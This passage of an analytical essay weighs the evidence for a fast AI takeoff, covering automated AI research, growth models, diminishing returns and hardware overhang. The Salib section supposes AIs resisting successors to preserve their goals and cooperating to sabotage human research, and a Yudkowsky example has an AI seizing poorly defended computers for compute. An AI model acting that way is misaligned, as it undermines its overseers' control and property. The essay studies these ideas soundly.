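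Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving the complex code that runs finished models for users.

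These are tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they thought an agent might succeed. Researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat despite progress. Because the tasks are selected this way, a high success rate doesn't mean that agents could do the rest of the job. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

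It is less clear whether agents could take over those decisions. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. However, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study that found such research still hard for the best agents. The study covered only two papers in depth, and the researchers acknowledged that they are known for their scepticism and that such evaluations rely heavily on judgement. They had recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Both results may be right, because choosing the next step in a project that someone else has set up is much easier than deciding what the project should be.

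Outsiders can check very little of this. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusually good access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic feared it would help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. CSET also points out that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release.

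### From automated tasks to faster progress

AI could do half of the research work without making AI progress twice as fast, or any faster at all. Agents might be doing tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, or finishing their part early and waiting for someone to read it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran into the second problem in its own engineering, where human review became the constraint once Claude wrote most of the code.

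Computer engineers describe the effect with Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The table gives some results.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 5 times as fast | AI 40 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.95 | 2 |
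| 75% | 2.5 | 3.72 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 8.16 | 10 |

If AI automates a quarter of the work, even an infinitely fast AI makes the whole only a third faster. The large gains come when people have very little left to do. This is one way the loop could look unimpressive for years and then speed up quickly, even if the AI itself keeps improving at the same rate.

Specialists disagree widely about how much faster research labour would have to get to double overall AI progress. In early 2026 Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, put that at about a fortyfold speed-up of labour and called it far too high. Redwood guessed that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and it understood a forecasting model from another group, the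 AI Futures Project, to imply about eightfold.

Under Amdahl's formula, a modest disagreement about how much of the time AI progress takes is spent on labour, rather than on waiting for computers, becomes an eightfold disagreement about how much agents must speed up that labour. If the overall speed-up is 2, fivefold labour implies that labour accounts for about 62% of the time, while fortyfold implies about 51%. Below 50%, no speed-up of labour would double the pace. None of the three groups derived its estimate from this formula, which is too simple for that purpose. For instance, it treats the list of tasks as fixed, when cheap agents may let researchers work in quite different ways.

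OpenAI's data illustrate why it is hard to infer progress from activity. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of agents. But the company's computing power had also grown a great deal over the same period, which allows more experiments whoever writes the code. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

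Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly solving the whole test fifteen months later. But as Anthropic pointed out, such scores can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

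Estimating k requires knowing how much of a new model's improvement came from the agents' work, and how much that improvement then added to the agents' next contribution. The published figures provide only part of this. Agents completed twice as large a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October as in March, so better models make better AI researchers. We still don't know how much the agents contributed to making the models better. Part of claim 1 has therefore passed a test, but the conditions for the part that would produce an explosion have not yet been met. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a much fairer test. If such a system does most of the research by then and progress is no faster, defenders will find it hard to argue that those conditions still haven't been met.

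### Whether AIs would choose to improve themselves

So far the only question has been whether AI systems can improve AI. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that they would want to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from premises that most defenders of fast takeoff share. A capable AI may end up with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it will find power and resources useful. And it is hard to make a more capable system pursue the goals its maker intended. People conclude that they should be wary of building AI smarter than themselves. Salib argues that an AI considering a smarter successor should draw the same conclusion. (When he writes that an AI would "fear" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.)

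His main example is an AI that makes paper clips. Its training rewarded it for making them, but because it always did so by bending metal, it came to pursue bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient, and comes to pursue casting. This is an improvement by the standard of the original rewards but a disaster for the bender, since the successor will use up the metal and may get rid of the bender. The bender can't simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of numbers inside the network that neither people nor AIs can yet read.

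Researchers have seen goals drift in this way. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were always scarce. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key, even though the spare ones were worthless.

According to Salib, what happens next depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: recognizing the danger of a smarter successor, improving AI, and making the successor share their goals. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks this one is the most likely because it runs from easiest to hardest. Nearly anyone can understand why a smarter rival might be dangerous, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to make an AI share their goals. An AI that gains the abilities in this order will understand the risk before it can improve itself, and will wait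 until it can do so safely. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly the human level, "at least if the AIs have their way". He thinks a few such AIs might even cooperate to sabotage human research.

Defenders of the standard view have not been persuaded. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, holds that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with nearly any goal. Salib disputes that premise, so restating it does little to settle the dispute, but it shows that Yudkowsky and Soares still hold the claim they had made optional.

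A better reply is that many improvements don't change an AI's goals. An AI could run on faster chips, use better tools, or make copies of itself that delete themselves when a task is done. Salib answers that copies may compete with one another, since training usually rewards a system only for what it produces itself. He adds that a large enough gain in speed might also change an AI's goals. This answer seems weak for short-lived copies working on a narrow task, and a great many of them could do a lot of AI research.

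Nearly every AI would also have to be cautious. Even if nine AIs hold back, a tenth will go ahead if it doesn't care about keeping its goals or if its goals are simple enough to pass on safely. An AI that expects its owners to replace it soon may decide it has little to lose.

The main difficulty with using Salib's argument against a fast takeoff is that people run the improvement loop. At OpenAI and Anthropic, researchers assign the tasks and decide which results go into the next model. An agent that fixes a bug in a training program contributes to its successor whether or not it has any view about being succeeded. Salib acknowledged that humans might improve AI with tools that have no awareness of their own goals, and called this a serious danger. He left this case out of his definition of self-improvement, which is reasonable for a paper about what AIs would choose, but it means that a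 fast takeoff could still happen even if he is right about their choices. This objection could fail if agents with settled goals of their own came to do most of the research, because people would then need their cooperation to keep the loop going.

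## Second candidate for the core: high returns to intelligence

An improvement loop leads to an explosion only if each round of research improves AI enough to speed up the next, whoever does the research. Defenders of a fast takeoff often say that the returns to intelligence are high, which combines two claims. One is that research effort makes AI much better. The other is that better AI can achieve much more in the wider world, such as proofs, medicines or power over rivals. Either claim could be true without the other. AI research could hit diminishing returns next year while existing systems went on to transform medicine, or AI could become a thousand times more efficient while each clinical trial still took years.

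### When research speeds itself up

Economists have a standard way to model how research improves a technology. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies a simple model of this kind to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. If researchers find a way to get the same results from half the chips, A doubles. Let E be the amount of research effort. Then:

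growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. A lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is 1, the same effort yields half as much growth each time the software becomes twice as good.

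While people do the research, firms have to keep adding researchers to hold the pace. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the firms add no chips. Each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A, and we can write A in place of E:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every gain in A raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If β is larger, progress slows but never stops, unlike a chain reaction with k below 1, which dies out. Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at r = 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

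For example, suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling after automation takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, and ten doublings multiply A by 1,024.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for a 1,024-fold gain | First doubling needed to get there in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.5 years | 53 years | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | 2.4 months |
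| 1.2 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 16 days | 3.3 years | 7.3 months |

An r above 1 is therefore not enough for a takeoff within weeks. Even at r = 2, the first three doublings take two-thirds of the 3.3 years, so people would see fairly ordinary progress for a long time and then a very sudden rise.

The speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Forethought expects it to take much less time than a doubling does today, because soon after automation a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If the first doubling took one month, the 6.3 years at r = 1.2 would become 6.3 months. Even at r = 0.7, software would improve 32-fold in about ten months before the slowdown became severe. Arguments about whether r exceeds 1 tend to obscure the fact that this alone doesn't determine how fast a takeoff is.

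A 1,024-fold gain in efficiency lets developers run the same AI on about a thousandth of the chips, or about a thousand copies of it on the same number. It doesn't make the AI a thousand times as clever. Developers can use the spare chips to train a more capable model, but the equation has no term for how much more capable it would be.

### From weeks to months or years

In 2008 Yudkowsky estimated that FOOM would take weeks or hours, though he soon allowed that two years would also count. Forethought wrote in 2025 that the first systems to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones "within months", even with fixed computing power. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), superintelligence arrives about a year after an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence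 explosion?*, Davidson (2026) drew growth curves that shoot upward five to eight months after automation if r is above 1.

The people making these forecasts are mostly not the people who argued for FOOM, and they used different models, so the apparent retreat is mostly not a case of people revising their own forecasts. The newer forecasts also measure from a later point. Yudkowsky's weeks began at some unspecified point in an AI's development, whereas Forethought's months begin when AI can do all of AI research. On the newer version, years like 2026, in which AI does part of the work, come before the takeoff and can't count against its speed.

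The figure of weeks was never in the core, since Yudkowsky loosened it before any prediction had failed. But the core must include some upper limit, because nobody would call a 53-year rise a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's two years is the nearest thing to a stated limit. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. At that starting pace, a 1,024-fold gain would take about 20 months if r is 2 and just over three years if r is 1.2. A defender who accepts the two-year limit must therefore hold that r is well above 1 or that automation will greatly shorten the first doubling.

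### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They reason that if both have grown steadily, the added inputs must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation, this happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A.

Forethought collected evidence on how fast efficiency has grown. For image recognition, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Rougher studies found halving times of four to six months for translation, four months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14. The cost of running an equally good language model halved faster, about every 3.6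 months, but this partly reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months, a fourfold efficiency gain each year.

Other estimates are similar or higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, equivalent to halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing power needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That range is for later developers matching an ability that some model already has, which may be easier than reaching it first, since they know it can be done and can sometimes learn from the earlier model's output.

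Much less is known about the growth of research effort. The growth rates of effort in this table are illustrative.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4-fold | 2 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 5.9 | 3 |

Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than that number, which puts r above 1. Counting the computing power that researchers use for experiments would lower r, because computing power has grown quickly too. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from an estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision and, after several adjustments, settled on a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes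 12 months, a 1,024-fold gain would take about two and a half years with an r of 3.6 and about 18,000 years with an r of 0.4.

Even 1.2 may be too high, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a new network design gives a 1.1-fold gain in a small run but a fourfold gain in one 100,000 times as large. Training runs have been growing, so some of the gains attributed to software in past figures appeared only because firms also bought more chips. Those gains would not appear in a takeoff on fixed hardware.

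Davidson illustrated the correction with made-up numbers for a company that trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power it used in 2025. Its old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match the new model, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tries the new methods at the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the real distortion is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before computing power has grown much. With his made-up numbers, though, efficiency grows about a quarter more slowly, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. The median is so close to the threshold that a correction of this size would change the prediction from an explosion to progress that peters out. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate the real correction.

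The source of the gains also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each combination of the public training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods only 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling roughly every 13 months. That is half the pace Forethought assumed, perhaps because some gains appear only at larger scale. AI systems doing research could also filter and write training data, but the gains people made by collecting more of the internet may be a poor guide to how fast AI systems would improve the data.

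### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim that intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than anyone has offered. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite, including that good ideas become harder to find and that exponential growth in resources often brings only steady improvement in performance.

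For the first, he draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues (2020). The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, as Moore's law describes. But by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace as in the early 1970s. Thorstad infers that an AI improving itself would also find improvements increasingly hard to make.

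Defenders can accept that ideas get harder to find, which means β is above zero, because an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the doublings in density by the doublings in effort gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. If chips had designed their own successors, and each doubling in density had doubled the design effort, progress would have accelerated enormously despite the diminishing returns.

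But chips are an unusually favourable case. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about a third for the productivity of the whole American economy. Thorstad's evidence therefore leaves open whether AI software is more like chips or more like the economy, and most of the dispute is about this question. Direct estimates of r for software fall between the values for chips and the economy, some above 1 and some below.

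His other argument is that computing power for chess programs has grown exponentially, while their ratings have risen by roughly the same number of points each year. He cites similar patterns in Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This reply is weaker for weather forecasting, where progress is measured in days of useful warning, a scale that roughly matches the practical value of the improvement.

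Chalmers had offered a different reason to expect high returns to intelligence. He observed that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. This suggests high returns near the human level, but it is weak evidence about the tenth or twentieth generation of machines, where Thorstad expects the returns to have fallen.

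An explosion that stopped after ten doublings would still upend most plans. But Thorstad is right that defenders have to supply the evidence for high returns. They can't move this claim to the protective belt, as they did with the claim that the self-improvement loop would carry AI past the human level, because without good returns on research an AI could improve itself indefinitely and never get far ahead of people quickly. The one exception is a burst of progress from a very fast start, in which case the conclusion depends on how many AI researchers the existing chips can run.

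### The speed-up of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that seemed to show research getting much more productive. The data concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score a model's predictions. For example, a tester shows the model "I really like" and notes the probability it gave to the next word, "chocolate". The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and 0.25 scores 1.39. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average score over a long text, and lower is better.

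OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical chance that a model gave to the correct next piece of text therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The Swedish technology site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reported that the later decline is four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend.

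AI agents did much more of OpenAI's research in 2026 than before, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, proposes an explanation for the drop in loss that doesn't depend on them. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If human researchers' improvements had accumulated and were then used all together, along with computing power that had been waiting for them, loss would drop sharply without any help from AI. The timing fits, and gw calls this the hypothesis to beat.

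Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI changed how it cuts text into the pieces that models predict. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so a better model could have had the same loss, and the figures may not correct for this. A flattened early trend would make the later one look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small.

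Loss also misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its developers' software rewards success. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how quickly they advance. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it because it leaves out much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

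Capability can improve a lot with little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, therefore shows a different history from OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. When loss began to fall sharply in 2026, neither the index nor METR's measure showed a matching break. According to Techkoll, METR suggests this is because models also differ in how well they use long stretches of output, and OpenAI's models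 have improved in that way at some times and in raw prediction at others.

The 2024 acceleration was not universal either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found no acceleration on one, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. This suggests some of the speed-up came from practice on particular skills, which is not quite the general improvement Good had in mind.

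METR judged that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, while growth in training compute had not sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) later questioned whether AI was the main cause. OpenAI's models began improving twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. If both companies sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may have reached the gains from reasoning later.

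Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that faster progress should somewhat raise confidence in an explosion, whether it came from more capable AI supplying much more research labour than he had expected or from a given amount of research yielding more progress. The exception would be if hiring or computing power for experiments had also sped up. But extra labour would be little evidence about r itself, and a one-time gain from a new training method need not repeat. Davidson concluded that the matter "could still go either way". The loss data don't change that, since estimating r from them would require knowing how much human and AI effort produced each fall in loss.

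### What better AI buys outside AI research

Better AI has produced large gains in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

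djbinder found no sign that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which can depend more on patient searching than on insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The best human mathematicians had worked on these problems for years, so human ability was evidently far below the ceiling in mathematics. This directly supports the claim that returns continue past the human level. It is harder to say how much of the return is to intelligence rather than to sheer effort. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. One person working full-time would need about 440 years to put in as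 many hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

Mathematics has the same advantage as Go. Checking a formal proof takes little computation, and nobody has to wait for anything to grow, react or heal. Drug development does involve such waits. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug for a lung disease, and had a candidate for further testing in about 18 months, by early 2021. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reported the results of a trial in 71 patients. If the AI had designed the drug instantly, the company would have reached that point in a little over four years instead of nearly six, with larger trials still to come.

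A better designer could also help by choosing drugs that work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, although each would take as long as before. Saving time and avoiding failures are different returns to intelligence, and slow experiments limit the first much more than the second.

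Yudkowsky has long thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would need few experiments. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagined a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple, and suggested that it would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. People waste much of the evidence they have, and an AI that read every biology paper together might find much that specialists have missed. But three frames of an apple could only suggest the theory as one candidate among others, and they contain no information about whether a new molecule damages the human liver. How many experiments an AI could skip depends on how much of the answer is already in the data. The axioms settle most of what anyone wants to know about a mathematical problem, but nobody knows how much the existing data contain about a drug.

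AI capabilities could take off quickly even if laboratory experiments were slow. An AI could become far better than people at mathematics, programming and persuasion without running physical experiments, and those abilities might be enough to give it great power. But slow experiments are a problem for the FOOM claim that an AI would quickly deliver decades' worth of new technology, because someone would still have to build and test the machines.

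## The assumption of spare hardware

An AI that could improve itself would still need computers to run on, and chip factories take years to build. People who expected a takeoff within weeks usually assumed that the computers would already exist. They thought that software was what was missing, and that chips would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for it. By the time somebody succeeded, the world would have far more computing power than one AI needs, and the AI could spread onto it at once.

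Forecasters call this surplus a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. If someone instead develops the software while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will cost a great deal and stay rare for a while.

### A mind on a desktop computer

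In December 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson touched on how much hardware a mind needs. Twenty years earlier the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted the speed of 2008's supercomputers and said they would match the human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was about right on the speed but had probably overestimated the brain's computing power. He suspected that a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly comparable to a human's. He argued that evolution had not been all that clever in designing the brain, and that neurons are so slow (about 100 steps a second) that the brain must use very inefficient methods. He added that his guess had "no real numbers behind it".

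On the same day, Yudkowsky described what an AI might do with spare hardware. In his example, an AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it plans for itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent them, and ends up with 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement would also run on 10,000 times the hardware, so it would be more likely to lead to another. Yudkowsky compared this to piling up uranium until a chain reaction starts.

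Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the premise more carefully, starting with an older argument that cheap hardware would soon lead people to the software for human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, gives reasons to doubt this argument. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had improved far less. Perhaps some discoveries have to come one after another, so that 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten years.

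They then considered two cases:

- If hardware is the bottleneck, someone will build the first human-level AI about as soon as a research project can afford the machine. There will be little computing power left over for extra copies, so an intelligence explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware improves.
- If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough. The longer the software takes, the larger the surplus, and the sharper the takeoff.

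Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware that can run it. For the original price of one adequate machine, you could then buy 1,024. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would probably be soft and a late one sharp, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

This argument was conditional, but others were more willing to say which case was true. Salamon (2011), who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. If so, there might be enough hardware to run the first AIs much faster than human speed. She and Luke Muehlhauser made the same argument in a 2012 paper.

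### How AI used up the spare hardware

In 2012 an image-recognition system called AlexNet set off the current boom in neural networks, which were already an old idea. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions, the most important thing about AlexNet was that its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a far bigger network than before in about a week. From 2012 to 2020 the computing power used in training runs doubled every six months. The review counts this heavily against Yudkowsky, who had insisted that algorithms mattered much more than computing power.

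Doubling every six months for eight years gives a 65,000-fold increase. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would account for a 16-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 4,000 came from developers using more chips, running them for longer and choosing chips better suited to the work. So in 2012 the world had far more hardware than AI researchers were using, and developers spent years working through this overhang while AI steadily improved.

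Neural networks improved with more computing power even when they were far from human level. Each improvement gave developers a reason to buy more hardware, so a surplus had little chance to build up. The overhang argument had relied on the assumption that extra hardware would be of little help for a long time, until a breakthrough made all of it useful at once.

Developers are still buying more hardware. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, so most of the growth comes from higher spending. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022.

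The clusters have grown quickly too, though not as fast as the training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The leading sites had about 100,000 in mid-2024. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the Memphis data centre of that name had 1.11 million, at a cost of $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI owns the site and builds its own AI models, but its rival Anthropic also uses it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists another site that Anthropic uses, in New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts, which is slightly more than Colossus 2 and compares with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego.

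Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is outside the top companies, so they still have some room to expand by taking more of what exists. But their share is growing, and within a few years it may be so large that they can expand only as fast as the world makes chips. Chip production would be hard to speed up, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

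The first of Shulman and Sandberg's two cases is much closer to what happened, so anyone who took their analysis as support for a sharp takeoff in 2011 should now take it as support for a softer one.

Yudkowsky's desktop guess was about what one could build, and nobody has shown that a human-level mind can't run on a desktop. A more efficient design is certainly possible. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a modern data centre needs as much electricity as a small city, and a person about as much as a large light bulb. At 100 watts each, about ten million people would use as much power as New Carlisle. But a fast takeoff from a desktop also requires the first human-level AI to be an efficient one. So far, developers have first reached each new ability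 with enormous computing power and later found ways to use less.

### Copies in place of idle computers

Most defenders of fast takeoff now rely on a different surplus. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the developer still has the chips and can use them to run many copies. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimated that if something like a language model reached human level, the hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at once.

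We can check the estimate against Grok 4's training run. Only the first figure below comes from a source, and the others are illustrative.

1. The run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations.
2. Suppose the model uses 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to produce each token, or piece of text. By a standard rule of thumb, a token takes two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10¹¹.
3. The operations that trained the model could therefore produce about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
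4. Suppose a copy working at a useful pace produces ten tokens a second, and that training took three months. Over another three months the same chips could keep about 16 million copies working.
5. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. If they were only a tenth as efficient, the number would fall to 1.6 million.

A model ten times as large, or one that needed ten times as long for each step, would cut the number of copies by another factor of ten. That would still leave 160,000 running day and night, so the conclusion that there would be many is fairly safe.

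Shulman and Sandberg had expected the opposite in their hardware-limited case, where the first AI would use nearly all the hardware its makers could afford and leave little for copies. The new premise corrects their failure to allow for a technology that takes far more hardware to create than to run. It also implies a more abrupt takeoff in that case, which was the softer of their two. Salamon's 2011 list of reasons for a fast transition already included the ease of copying software, separately from the surplus of hardware, so the premise isn't an excuse invented after the event.

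The correction also weakens an argument for developing AI quickly. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended rapid development partly by arguing that waiting would let spare hardware accumulate. But if training itself leaves spare hardware, developers create an overhang however early they start. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point and adds that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

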